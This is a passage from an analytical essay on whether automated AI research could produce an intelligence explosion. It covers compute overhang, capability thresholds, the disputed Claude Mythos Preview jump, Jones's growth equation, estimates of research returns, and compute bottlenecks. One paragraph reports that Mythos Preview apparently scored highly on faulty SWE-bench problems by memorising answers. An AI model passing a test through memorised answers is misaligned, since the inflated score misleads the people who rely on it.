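The other difficulty is coordination, because a million researchers need a million different useful tasks, and copies of one model tend to have the same ideas. Trammell suspects that Einstein and Niels Bohr together moved quantum mechanics forward faster than a hundred copies of Einstein would have. Developers may eventually solve this problem, since they can alter a neural network far more freely than anyone can alter a brain, but for now AI copies are much less varied than a human team of the same size.

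The outcome in Trammell's model depends on how fast methods of coordination improve:

- If they keep up with the growth of the AI workforce, the standard conclusions about an intelligence explosion are unchanged.
- If they improve more slowly than the workforce grows but faster than the technology itself, the explosion still happens, but takes longer.
- If they improve only enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without starting a continual acceleration.

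Hardly anyone has studied which case applies to AI research. Trammell suggests giving increasingly large groups of agents the same well-defined problem, such as making a small language model cheaper to train, for the same length of time to find the point where extra agents mostly repeat each other's work. Trammell still thinks automated research will probably lead to a technological explosion, but objects to inferring its timing or certainty from historical growth rates, which come from periods without such large workforces.

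### Spare computing power

Researchers use the word "overhang" for computing power that already exists but that current methods cannot turn into much capability. If chips keep accumulating while some important algorithm is missing, and the algorithm can run on those chips once someone finds it, AI could jump ahead without waiting for new factories and data centres. The jump would be bigger if the discovery came later, because more chips would already be available.

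The world's AI computing capacity had passed 15 million H100-equivalents by January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, so if they had acquired the rest, their combined compute would have grown three- to fivefold.

Suppose a discovery cuts the compute needed to run a model to a tenth, and its developer quadruples its chips by outbidding other users. The developer can run 40 times as many copies as soon as it has signed the contracts and moved the software. If effective compute normally grows 15-fold a year, as estimated from current trends in training, a 40-fold gain equals about 16 months of growth. Making that gain in one or two months would be a severe shock to competitors, but turning a minor laboratory into a dominant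 one would take a much larger discovery.

Chips that other people are using are also not really spare. Epoch AI expects a shortage soon if current trends continue, especially for the long-running work that agents do. A company whose AI earned far more per chip could outbid most other users, but competitors might refuse to sell at any price, and governments might block sales.

The argument from spare computing power was stronger in 2008, when Yudkowsky guessed that a desktop computer might be able to run a mind about as smart as a human's. If that were right, the world already had vastly more hardware than it needed and lacked only the insight into how to build such a mind. Today's developers train and run their models on nearly every chip they can afford, so a surplus is unlikely to build up.

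Reasoning models are probably the closest recent case to such a jump. Developers found a better way to use chips they already had, and progress sped up. Epoch AI estimates that the top score on its capabilities index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, and that METR's time horizon began growing 40% faster in October of that year. Scores rose faster but did not jump. The April date is five months before the first reasoning model came out, so either the date is imprecise or something else contributed.

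### Thresholds

Human brains are about three times the size of chimpanzee brains and broadly similar in structure, yet only humans have built cities and spacecraft. According to the threshold argument, this is evidence that a modest change in the underlying machinery can make an enormous difference to what a mind can achieve. If the same is true of artificial networks, the next increase in scale might produce a similar jump in AI abilities.

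Christiano replied in *Takeoff speeds* that evolution was not optimising for the things humans turned out to be good at. Natural selection favoured chimpanzees that survived and reproduced in their own environment, and skill at science or at accumulating culture hardly affected that. Simple changes that would have made an ape much better at technology could therefore go unmade for a very long time. Humans are also better at the tasks chimpanzees did evolve for, but by a much smaller margin. AI developers, by contrast, constantly measure useful abilities and train for them directly, so they should find the simple improvements early, while each is still small.

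This is a good reply for the abilities that developers measure well, but it is weaker for others, such as research judgment, where no program can check the answer. If an easy change would make a model good at choosing research directions, developers may not have worked on that ability hard enough to find it. A model's research judgment might resemble a chimpanzee's engineering ability, which evolution did not select for.

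Thresholds can also come from arithmetic. Suppose a job has 100 steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 96% of the time will finish with probability 0.96^100, which is below 2%. If developers halve the error rate three times, to 0.5% a step, the probability rises to 61%. Steady improvement on each step therefore makes a large difference to whether the whole job succeeds. Gaining a last missing skill has a similar effect. An AI that can do all of a job except one essential part still needs a person for that part, but once it learns the part it can do the job alone.

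Someone who had measured the error rate per step would have seen this coming. A customer who checked only for finished jobs would not.

### Jumps in older technologies

AI Impacts examined 37 trends in the history of technology for sudden jumps and found ten events that each put some measure more than a century ahead of its previous trend. The researchers chose trends where they suspected a jump, so ten in 37 exaggerates how common such events are.

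Several of the ten cases seem to involve a technology gaining its last missing skill. Aeroplanes had been faster than ships for years, but until 1919 none could carry enough fuel to cross the Atlantic without stopping. The speed of an Atlantic crossing jumped when one did. Telegraphs had worked over land for years before the cable of 1858 carried a message across the ocean. In both cases a technology that was already superior had lacked one thing it needed for a particular job. AI could plausibly surprise an employer or an army by gaining the last skill it needs.

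Nuclear weapons gave the largest jump, equal to thousands of years of progress in the energy released per kilogram of explosive. They relied on a physical process that earlier explosives did not use. The size of the jump still depends on the measure, since it isn't clear that the first bombs delivered their energy more cheaply than ordinary explosives. The steamship *Great Eastern*, also from 1858, was far larger than any earlier ship, mainly because its builders decided to put so much iron into one ship. It is the closest example on the list to an overhang, because existing resources were suddenly concentrated on one project. The survey offers little evidence about copying, because none of the ten technologies was a worker that its owner could duplicate.

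### The disputed case of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave access only to selected partners, citing a large increase in capabilities, above all in cybersecurity. *How good is Mythos?*, published the following month, compared the model's public test results with the trends before it. Epoch AI returned to the cybersecurity results in June. The estimates range from almost no jump to more than half a year's progress at once:

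| Test | Trend used for comparison | Months ahead | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's version of the Epoch index | Anthropic's models | 5–7 | not given |
| Epoch index, reconstructed | All laboratories | 1 | −1 to 3.7 |
| Epoch index with a different mix of benchmarks | All laboratories | 2 | 0.3 to 4.5 |
| Cybersecurity tests, May | All laboratories | 0.75 | 90th percentile 2.6 |
| Cybersecurity tests, June | All laboratories | 7 | 3 to 13 |

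The disagreement about general ability is mainly about which trend to use. In *Claude Mythos #3*, Zvi reports Naam's view that Claude models had been well behind OpenAI's and had now moved narrowly ahead, so one company had caught up but the field as a whole had not accelerated. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, doubts that Naam's comparison is meaningful. Zvi thinks it is, but prefers to compare Claude with earlier Claude models, and there he sees a break in the trend. Both descriptions can be true, because one company can make a sudden gain that matters a great deal to its rivals even when the best available AI is only a month or two ahead of schedule.

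One of the most dramatic individual results was probably spurious. Mythos Preview scored 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, which put it ten months ahead of trend. But OpenAI had already found that at least 16.4% of the problems were faulty, so a model that solved only the sound ones would score at most about 83.6%. Mythos Preview must therefore have passed more than half of the faulty problems, and *How good is Mythos?* suggests that it had memorised some of the answers.

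In cybersecurity, by contrast, the evidence for a jump grew stronger as better tests appeared. In May, Mythos Preview looked roughly equal to OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) explains that some of the early results came from an unfinished version of Mythos Preview, and that several tests were too easy to separate the two models. With the finished version and harder tests, Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of trend and GPT-5.5 about three. Most of these tests measure how well a model turns a known software flaw into a working attack, and on that skill the jump looks real.

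An exercise by the UK's AI Security Institute shows how the choice of measure can create a threshold. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps of a simulated attack on a company network, and it did so in three of ten attempts. Claude Opus 4.6 had reached step 28 in its best attempt. The number of completed attacks therefore rose from zero to three, but the average number of steps completed was only slightly above trend.

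Finding flaws is a different skill from exploiting them, and extra copies may explain much of the apparent jump in finding them. Among 21 organisations, counts of serious vulnerabilities were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. Anthropic had offered partners up to $100 million in credits to search their code. Many copies can search different parts of a program at the same time, so with that much money an older model might have found many of the same flaws. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, heavily checked software that other AI tools had already scanned.

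As far as anyone outside Anthropic can tell, AI improving itself did not cause the jump. The company attributed the gains it could identify to human research, and Zvi notes that the measurement came too early to reflect any help from Mythos Preview. Anthropic judged that its successor, Mythos 5, which followed in June, was on the expected trendline for AI research ability and only modestly better than Mythos Preview at cyberattacks.

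## When AI that improves AI would keep speeding up

Copying a capable model gives its developer a large one-time increase in research labour, but an intelligence explosion requires each improvement in AI to bring the next one sooner. Better AI enlarges the research workforce, but researchers make the easiest discoveries first, so a workforce of the same size makes slower progress over time. Whether progress keeps accelerating depends on which effect is stronger.

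Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, illustrates this with a toy example in which AI systems write research papers. One AI writes one paper a month. Once it has written two, its developer can run two AIs on the chips that used to run one. Suppose the next doubling takes 6 papers and the one after it 18. Two AIs need three months to write 6 papers, and four AIs need four and a half months to write 18, so progress slows down even though the workforce keeps doubling. If the three doublings instead take 2, 3 and 4.5 papers, they last 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and progress speeds up. Discoveries get harder in both cases, but progress speeds up only when the research needed for each doubling grows by less than a factor of two, because the workforce doubles each time.

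### The growth equation

The usual way to make this precise comes from the economist Charles Jones, who in 1995 wrote down an equation for technological progress in a whole economy. Write A for the level of AI software, measured for example by how many AI researchers a fixed stock of chips can run, and E for research effort. Then

dA/dt = θ × E^λ × A^(1−β),

where dA/dt is the speed at which software improves and θ is a constant.

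The exponent λ reflects how much researchers duplicate each other's work. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If doubling the workforce makes discovery only 1.5 times as fast, as in the earlier example, λ is about 0.6.

The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of software, θ × E^λ × A^(−β). If software doubles while effort stays the same, the growth rate falls to 2^(−β) times its previous value. The growth rate halves if β = 1 and falls by about 30% if β = 0.5.

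For any positive β, then, a constant number of researchers produces slower and slower growth. The Oxford researcher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains that in Jones's original account a growing population made up for this. An automated laboratory would get its growing population from its own discoveries. If AI does all the research, and the number of AI researchers is proportional to A, then E = cA for some constant c. Substituting this into the growth rate gives

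growth rate = θ × c^λ × A^(λ−β).

Whether progress accelerates now depends on whether λ is larger than β. Researchers express this as the ratio r = λ/β, the returns to research effort. If r is below 1, the growth rate gradually falls toward zero as software improves. If r is exactly 1, the growth rate stays constant, so growth is exponential. If r is above 1, every improvement raises the growth rate.

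When λ = 1, r is also the number of times software doubles each time cumulative research doubles. In that case, the equation makes A^β rise in proportion to cumulative research, so doubling the research multiplies A by 2^(1/β). That is 1/β doublings, which equals r. If r is 2, for example, software doubles twice each time cumulative research doubles.

AI research may not follow this equation. Eth and Davidson defend it partly by analogy. The cost of transistors and solar panels has fallen by a steady percentage with each doubling of cumulative production, for decades and over several orders of magnitude. Across the economy, research effort has grown exponentially while income per person has grown at a slower exponential rate, which is what a low r would produce. They concede that most of this evidence is speculative or indirect. The equation also describes a laboratory with no human researchers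 left. Davidson and Houlden (2025) model the transition, in which AI takes over a growing share of the work from humans.

### Adding up the doublings

With λ = 1, each doubling of software takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last, but twice as many AI researchers do it. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. That is about 0.89 times as long when r = 1.2, and about 1.19 times as long when r = 0.8.

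Forethought guesses that software might double every month or two once AI has taken over all the research. If the first doubling takes one month, the equation gives these totals:

| Improvement in software | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000-fold (10 doublings) | 25 months | 10 months | 6.3 months |
| Million-fold (20 doublings) | 14 years | 20 months | 8.3 months |
| Billion-fold (30 doublings) | 79 years | 30 months | 8.9 months |

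The times in the last column hardly rise. They are partial sums of the infinite series 1 + 0.89 + 0.79 + …, which adds up to 1/(1 − 0.891), or about 9.2 months. Under the equation, A therefore doubles infinitely many times within 9.2 months. Mathematicians call this a finite-time singularity, meaning that A passes every finite number before a definite date.

No real laboratory could do this, because after thirty doublings the next one would have to take less than a day. A fixed stock of chips can also do only so many operations a second, and any program that does a researcher's thinking must use some of them. Chan and colleagues accept that r must eventually fall below 1 for reasons like these. Progress could also stop well short of the physical limits. Ord points out that the best possible neural network may be much worse than the best possible algorithm for the same chips, and that available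 training data may lack much of what a model would need to learn some skills. People who use the equation generally expect it to fail before progress becomes infinite, but think it may fit well over a large range of improvement.

In the table's first row, where r is 0.8, progress slows from the start, but software still improves 1,000-fold in about two years. With r at 0.7, Eth and Davidson calculate a roughly 30-fold improvement in the first ten months. So although an r below 1 rules out a runaway process, software could still improve very fast for a year or two if automation has already sped up research a lot.

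### What the data say about r

Since no laboratory is fully automated, researchers estimate r from human research. When software efficiency and research effort both grow at steady rates, A^β must grow as fast as E^λ, so r equals the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. If software efficiency doubles every nine months and the number of researchers doubles every twelve, r is 12/9, or about 1.33.

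The best data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess program. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* summarises work by Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho, who used the program's public development records. Stockfish's developers estimate how much each update improves its playing strength. Erdil and colleagues converted those gains into the extra computing time that would have produced the same improvement, and measured effort by the number of tests run on proposed changes. They estimate r at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. If the error is roughly normal, there is about a 13% chance that the true value exceeds 1.

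For four other kinds of software, the researchers had only one average rate of progress each, which they compared with the number of people publishing on the subject. All four central estimates were above 1, but none significantly. Because each estimate rests on a single data point, it also depends heavily on the researchers' prior assumptions. Ho and Whitfill (2025), whose estimates Chan and colleagues use, found central values between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI research.

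| Field | Central estimate of r | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| US economy | 0.25 to 0.32 | not given |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | standard error 0.15 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | includes 1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 | includes 1 |
| Solvers for logical formulas | 3.5 | includes 1 |
| Three AI subfields (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.2 to 1.9 | 0.73–2.09, 0.38–2.71 and 1.07–3.21 |

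Epoch AI gives the chess result the most weight because chess has the best data. Forethought considers image recognition more relevant because frontier AI systems have more in common with image classifiers than with chess engines. Relevance seems the better guide, since estimates of r range from 0.25 to 3.5 across fields, and a precise figure for the wrong field is weak evidence about AI research. But the relevant estimates are too imprecise to settle whether r is above 1. In two of Ho and Whitfill's three subfields, the 90% interval extends well below 1.

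Other recent estimates are also close to the threshold. Tadepalli puts the returns on efficiency at 1.07 (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52), in a model that has a separate condition for how fast AI takes over new research tasks. Eth and Davidson lower their best guess to between 0.5 and 2 to account for a fixed stock of chips. An r above 1 is therefore quite plausible, perhaps somewhat more likely than not, but nobody has established it.

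### Ten times today's pace

Chan and colleagues calculate how quickly progress would speed up under such estimates. They average Ho and Whitfill's central values to get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which makes r about 1.39. The growth rate is then proportional to A^0.39, so each doubling of software makes progress about 1.31 times as fast, and the next doubling takes about 76% as long. Progress becomes ten times as fast after roughly 8.5 doublings. A recent estimate is that software improvements alone double training efficiency every 4.5 months. If the first doubling takes that long, all 8.5 would take about 17 months. A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

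The calculation starts when AI does all the research. It assumes that r stays constant, that research labour grows in proportion to software quality, and that shortages of data and experimental compute don't slow progress. It also makes the cautious assumption that the first doubling takes as long as a doubling does today, which leaves out any jump in speed from replacing thousands of human researchers with millions of AI ones. If the first doubling took one month instead, the pace would rise tenfold from that faster start in just under four months.

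The value of λ is harder to defend. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, so researchers help each other more than they duplicate each other's work. Ord and Tadepalli both restrict λ to 1 or less. Steady growth rates determine the ratio of λ to β but give little information about either number alone, so it is more reasonable to lower both exponents and keep r at 1.39 than to lower only λ. Lowering λ to 1 while leaving β at 1.01 would reduce r to 0.99 and eliminate the acceleration. If both exponents are lowered, the acceleration still happens but takes longer, as the table shows. Every row starts with a doubling time of 4.5 months.

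| r | λ | Time until progress is ten times as fast | Software improvement by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.39 | 1.40 | 17 months | 370-fold |
| 1.39 | 1 | 23 months | 3,900-fold |
| 1.39 | 0.5 | 44 months | 15 million-fold |
| 1.9 | 1 | 14 months | 130-fold |
| 1.2 | 1 | 37 months | 1 million-fold |

So r determines whether progress accelerates, but the difference between λ and β determines how quickly. The last column is the more demanding test. By the best-known estimate, algorithms for language models improved slightly less than 100,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. For progress to become ten times as fast at r = 1.2, algorithms would have to improve by ten times that much without any additional chips, which is much harder to believe than a 370-fold improvement.

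Another reason to treat the 17 months with care is that the equation must fail somewhere before the singularity it predicts. Its growth rate is inversely proportional to the time left before the singularity, so progress reaches ten times its starting pace when 90% of the time from the start to the singularity has passed. With Chan and colleagues' numbers, the singularity comes at 19 months, only two months after the tenfold pace. Predicting a moderate acceleration, such as a doubling of the pace after nine or ten months, requires the equation to hold over a much smaller range.

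### Reasons to doubt the estimates

The historical estimates come from a period when compute was growing very fast, and some of the measured gains, such as the transformer's, depend on scale. Researchers may also have found easy gains at each new scale because nobody had worked at that scale before. With the stock of chips fixed, they would lose both advantages. Even a modest effect from growing compute would change the conclusion. If it was responsible for 28% of the measured efficiency gains, an estimated r of 1.39 would really be 1.

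That is entirely possible, and this dependence on scale seems to be the most serious reason to doubt the existing estimates. A separate worry is that a shortage of compute for experiments would delay future research, which would reduce the effective returns further.

Other omissions make the estimates of r too low. Most estimates cover only pretraining, so they miss gains from better fine-tuning, prompting and tools. Forethought cites an analysis in which a single such innovation often improved performance in a particular domain as much as increasing training compute more than fivefold. If researchers included these gains, software would appear to have improved faster for the same effort, and their estimates of r would rise.

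Counting authors is also a crude way to measure effort. A narrow definition of language-model research leaves out computer vision researchers whose ideas were used in it, and a broad one includes many people who contributed nothing. These errors distort r only if the number of miscounted people grew at a different rate from the rest, but they can push it up or down. A better estimate would need data that only the companies have on how much of their research spending goes to staff, to experiments and to running AI systems that do research. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report this data.

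Another problem is that the estimates for AI mostly measure how much compute it takes to train a model, while the loop depends on how many AI researchers a developer can run. The two may improve together. OpenAI found that the compute needed to run image-recognition systems of a given quality halved every 15 months, and the compute needed to train them every 16. The link is less certain for research agents. A developer can also use more efficient training to build a more capable model instead of running more copies, and nobody knows how many extra researchers a given gain in capability is worth. Ord says that an equation of this type describes a "labour explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion. He regards it as something of a lower bound, since AI could also work on making itself more intelligent whenever that was more productive.

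Even a correct estimate of r for the past decade would only be an average, and r could fall as the good ideas run out. Suppose r starts at 1.2, with λ = 1, and drops by 0.05 with each doubling of software. Progress speeds up for four doublings, until it is about 35% faster than at the start, and then slows down. A tenfold acceleration requires r to stay above 1 over many doublings, which a past average can't show.

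Finally, economists have tested equations like this one on economies that grow by a few per cent a year, whereas an automated laboratory might double its workforce in a few months. The equation leaves out Trammell's limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once, so it probably overstates the speed of an explosion even if r is above 1.

### How long each round takes

The equation also treats improvement as continuous, so that every gain immediately helps to produce the next. In practice, developers improve AI in rounds. They have to find an improvement, build it into a system and put that system to work before the improvement can contribute to research. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time. It may be seconds for an agent that rewrites the software around itself, months for a new pretraining run, and decades for a new way to manufacture chips.

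Ord proves that when improvement comes in rounds, a singularity requires both that the rounds get shorter so quickly that infinitely many fit into a finite time, and that the total improvement over all of them has no upper limit. If only finitely many rounds finish before a given date, and each adds a finite amount, then A is still finite on that date. If infinitely many finish by then, and their gains add up without limit, A has passed every finite level.

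Infinitely many rounds of improvement can fit into a finite time only if the rounds shorten fast enough. Rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 of a year, and so on, add up to two years, but the total for rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a year, and so on, grows without limit. In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a model of the first kind. Suppose AI does the work of doubling the speed of computers, and the first doubling takes two years. The same AI on the faster computers would need only one year for the next doubling, then six months, and the series would end in a singularity after four years. This works only if someone can design and manufacture each new generation of chips in half the time of the last, indefinitely.

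With rounds of constant length, growth can be faster than any exponential and still be finite on every date. For example, a quantity that squares every year, going from 10 to 100 to 10,000, eventually overtakes anything growing at a constant percentage rate. Under Jones's equation, any growth faster than exponential ends in a singularity, but Ord argues that this comes from the equation's mathematical form, not from anything known about AI. Growth can also be faster than exponential without a singularity in continuous time. If each AI researcher's contribution grew with the logarithm of the number of researchers, because they learned a little from one another, then dA/dt would be proportional to A log A, and growth would be doubly exponential with no singularity.

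The length of the rounds matters long before growth approaches infinity. Suppose Chan and colleagues' numbers hold, but improved AI joins the research only once every three months, roughly the length of a long training run today. Progress then becomes ten times as fast after about 27 months instead of 17, and after 18 months software has improved 18-fold instead of about 1,900-fold. The actual delay would probably be shorter, because developers can upgrade a model between long training runs. But as the doublings get shorter, a fixed delay takes up a growing share of each one.

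Ord thinks it very unlikely that anyone could bring the generation time arbitrarily close to zero. In an explosion limited by a minimum generation time, he suggests, progress would probably start at the exponential rate that human researchers can sustain, then accelerate as AI takes over and generations get shorter. Once the generation time reaches its minimum, growth may settle into a new and much faster exponential, and then level off as the remaining improvements run out. The acceleration would be temporary, and its size would depend largely on how far automation could shorten the generation time. Ord therefore suggests requiring frontier laboratories to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for later training on tasks with checkable answers.

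This makes a runaway process hard to recognise while it is happening. Suppose A, some measure of AI, grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. Someone who expected Jones's equation to hold would conclude that a singularity was coming, but if growth kept rising by ten percentage points a month, A would follow the curve e^(0.05t²), which is finite on every date. Similarly, an r above 1 over the past ten years is evidence for an explosion but can't confirm one, and an r below 1 can't rule one out, because the outcome depends on how the returns and the generation time behave at levels nobody has reached.

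The choice of measure can also mislead. A model's time horizon could in principle become infinite, but that would only mean that the model never failed at the kinds of task in the test. It might still learn more slowly than a person or lack creativity.

Ord's argument weakens the case for unbounded growth, which hardly anyone was defending, much more than the case for a dangerous acceleration. If automation made research ten times as fast and the speed-up then stopped growing, the curve would keep the same shape, but each year would bring as much progress as a decade at the human pace.

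## Limits from experiments, training time and data

An equation that counts only researchers leaves out the chips they need. Researchers usually test a change to a model by training one version with the change and one without, then comparing the two. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used only a tenth of its 2024 research and development compute for final training runs, and the rest for experiments and other training that did not feed directly into a public product.

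In a software intelligence explosion, research labour multiplies while the stock of chips stays the same. The extra researchers help at first, because they design better experiments and waste fewer. But once they use the chips about as well as anyone could, more researchers achieve almost nothing. Progress then slows, since each discovery takes more experiments than the last.

AI systems that do research also run on chips, so running them leaves fewer chips for the experiments they propose. Cunningham and colleagues quote a July 2026 statement by OpenAI that the share of its research compute used to run AI coders had grown 100-fold in six months.

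### How far labour can replace compute

Economists describe the trade-off between two inputs with the elasticity of substitution, σ. A standard formula that holds it constant is

Y = [αK^ρ + (1−α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = 1 − 1/σ,

where Y is the pace of research, K is compute for experiments, L is research labour and α is the weight on compute. If σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and enough labour can make up for a shortage of compute. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and a fixed amount of compute puts a ceiling on the pace however much labour there is. At exactly 1 the formula becomes Y = K^α × L^(1−α).

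Suppose a laboratory multiplies its research labour by 100 and keeps its chips fixed, and both inputs have equal weight. If the elasticity of substitution between them is 1, research goes 100^0.5 = 10 times as fast. If it is 0.5 (ρ = −1), research goes 1/(0.5 + 0.5/100) = 1.98 times as fast. Even with unlimited labour, it would then go only twice as fast.

| Elasticity σ | ρ | Pace with 100× labour | Pace with 1,000,000× labour | Ceiling |
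|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | 2.0× | 2.0× | 2× |
| 0.71 | −0.4 | 3.9× | 5.6× | 5.7× |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 6.0× | 24× | 32× |
| 0.91 | −0.1 | 7.7× | 109× | 1,024× |
| 1 | 0 | 10× | 1,000× | none |
| 2 | 0.5 | 30× | 250,000× | none |

Epoch AI has used this formula to argue against a long software explosion. Its argument, quoted in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), borrows an elasticity of 0.7 between labour and capital in American manufacturing. If AI research were similar, Epoch AI argued, the explosion would end before efficiency had improved tenfold. Forethought calculates that this elasticity would cap the pace of progress at about six times today's. Economists' estimates of ρ for various industries run from −1.2 to −0.15, which correspond to ceilings of roughly 2 to 100 times today's pace.

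Even an elasticity of 1, which removes the ceiling, may not be enough for an explosion. If labour and compute have equal weights, doubling labour makes research only 1.41 times as fast, so the returns to research effort, r, must exceed 2 instead of 1 for progress to accelerate. If compute has two thirds of the weight, r must exceed 3. The central estimates of r for AI fields are lower, between 1.2 and 1.9.

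Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, doubts in *State of play of AI progress* that laboratories so short of compute would give "AI researchers in the datacenter" free rein over billions of dollars' worth of it. Lambert also thinks that big gains in research speed come more from compute than from ability. The shortage is a good reason to expect laboratories to be cautious at first, but a weaker reason to expect the caution to last, because a company whose AI researchers kept making its models need less compute would soon free more chips than those researchers used. In *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert accepts that AI may now be starting to improve itself, but calls the process lossy.

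### Two readings of the same purchases

Manufacturing is a poor guide to AI research, so Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity from AI companies' behaviour. Their data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 observations, each of one company in one year. Headcounts came from a business database. Wages came from company accounts where possible, and otherwise from sources such as job adverts and salary websites. They priced compute at the rental rates of the chips each company was probably using.

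A company that wants to do its research as cheaply as possible will use more of whichever input has become cheaper, and the elasticity measures how strongly it responds. Whitfill and Wu derive the equation

ln(K/H) = σ × ln(w/p) + constant,

where H is the number of staff, w is the wage and p is the price of compute. Compute became far cheaper relative to staff over the decade, and the companies used far more of it per employee. The resulting estimate of σ is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. At that elasticity, a company would respond to a halving of the relative price of compute by using six times as much per employee. Labour and compute would be strong substitutes.

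Their second version counts experiments instead of operations. If researchers learn something useful only from experiments close in size to the largest models, the input that matters is research compute divided by the compute of a frontier training run. For example, if compute becomes ten times cheaper while frontier runs grow 100-fold, each near-frontier experiment costs ten times as much. These experiments did become more expensive relative to staff, yet the share of spending on wages fell, as it would if staff could not replace the experiments. This version gives an elasticity of −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The model does not allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At an elasticity of zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

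The companies may have bought more research compute because it was cheap, or because bigger models needed bigger experiments. In the first case, an explosion requires only that r exceed 1. In the second, ideas would have to get easier to find as software improves, and then even a constant number of human researchers would produce an explosion. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible.

Neither estimate deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. So in their data, the number of frontier-sized experiments a company could run never changes. They acknowledge that this could make the second estimate badly wrong, since it is meant to show how companies trade those experiments off against staff.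 The ratio is also in doubt. Cunningham and colleagues cite a figure that implies nine times as much compute outside final training runs as in them, though the two figures may not count the same things.

The first estimate is more fragile than its standard error suggests. Whitfill and Wu describe the results of their robustness tests as qualitatively similar, but when they calculated compute prices differently, the elasticity fell from 2.58 to 0.89. That value would make labour and compute mild complements, although it is not significantly below 1. When they used only data from 2020 onwards, the estimate was 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67. Whitfill and Wu, with Cunningham and other colleagues, now call the findings inconclusive.

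One proposal is for laboratories to give different teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and compare their progress. A much cheaper alternative is to ask research managers how much faster they would go with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Their answers would be subjective, but informed by having to trade off researchers against compute every week.

### Getting more from the same chips

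Forethought replies that in the settings behind the manufacturing estimates, the ratio of labour to capital typically varied by only about a factor of two, whereas an explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. Long-run estimates are also higher, probably because firms reorganise to use whatever they have plenty of, and fast-thinking AIs might reorganise a laboratory in weeks. The estimates also describe the effect of adding workers rather than improving their ability. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher went from the level of a company's median employee to that of its best.

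More efficient training is another way to ease the shortage of compute for experiments. When training becomes twice as efficient, a laboratory can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability on the same chips. This does not help if experiments must be close to the scale of the largest training runs, because the gain makes those runs more powerful by the same factor. Forethought responds that training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI compute for a decade, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run has fallen, yet algorithms kept improving. That is decent evidence against a strict limit, but the leading companies' own compute grew much faster than the world's, so the number of near-frontier experiments they could run may have fallen much less.

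Researchers can also use small models to predict results in large ones. Chan and colleagues note that researchers already do this from very small scales. In Whitfill and Wu's model, a laboratory that can trust experiments a thousandth the size of a frontier run can do a thousand times as many with the same compute. But this is a one-time gain, and it doesn't change the conditions for an explosion unless the predictions keep improving, so that ever smaller experiments suffice. A laboratory that tested only tiny models might also discard improvements that, like the transformer, help mainly at large scale.

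The most direct evidence is about choosing better experiments. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave 20 models and 24 human experts AI research problems, each with a budget of 40 hours on one H100 chip. The model or expert described the experiments and interpreted the results, and the same separate AI coder did the programming for everyone. A model that matched the best expert's score in half the chip time had a compute multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Among frontier models, the multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

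For work of this kind, a multiplier of 2.3 is as good as a chip 2.3 times as fast, and it raises the ceiling in the formula by the same factor. If the multiplier kept doubling every three months, it would grow 16-fold in a year, and a shortage of chips would matter far less. But the problems fit on one chip and had quick, reliable scoring. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the eight problems, the multipliers of the two models tested fell by half or slightly more. With so few problems, neither drop was statistically significant. The quality of the models' final results, ignoring chip time, doubled only every 14.6 months and showed no acceleration. So the models have mostly become quicker at reaching results that experts could also reach.

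Jaffe and Sherburn also tested whether more thinking can replace experiments. When they made Claude Opus 5.0 keep reasoning between experiments instead of sitting idle, it used chip time 1.38 times as efficiently but cost 53% more. The confidence interval for the efficiency ratio runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so there may be no effect.

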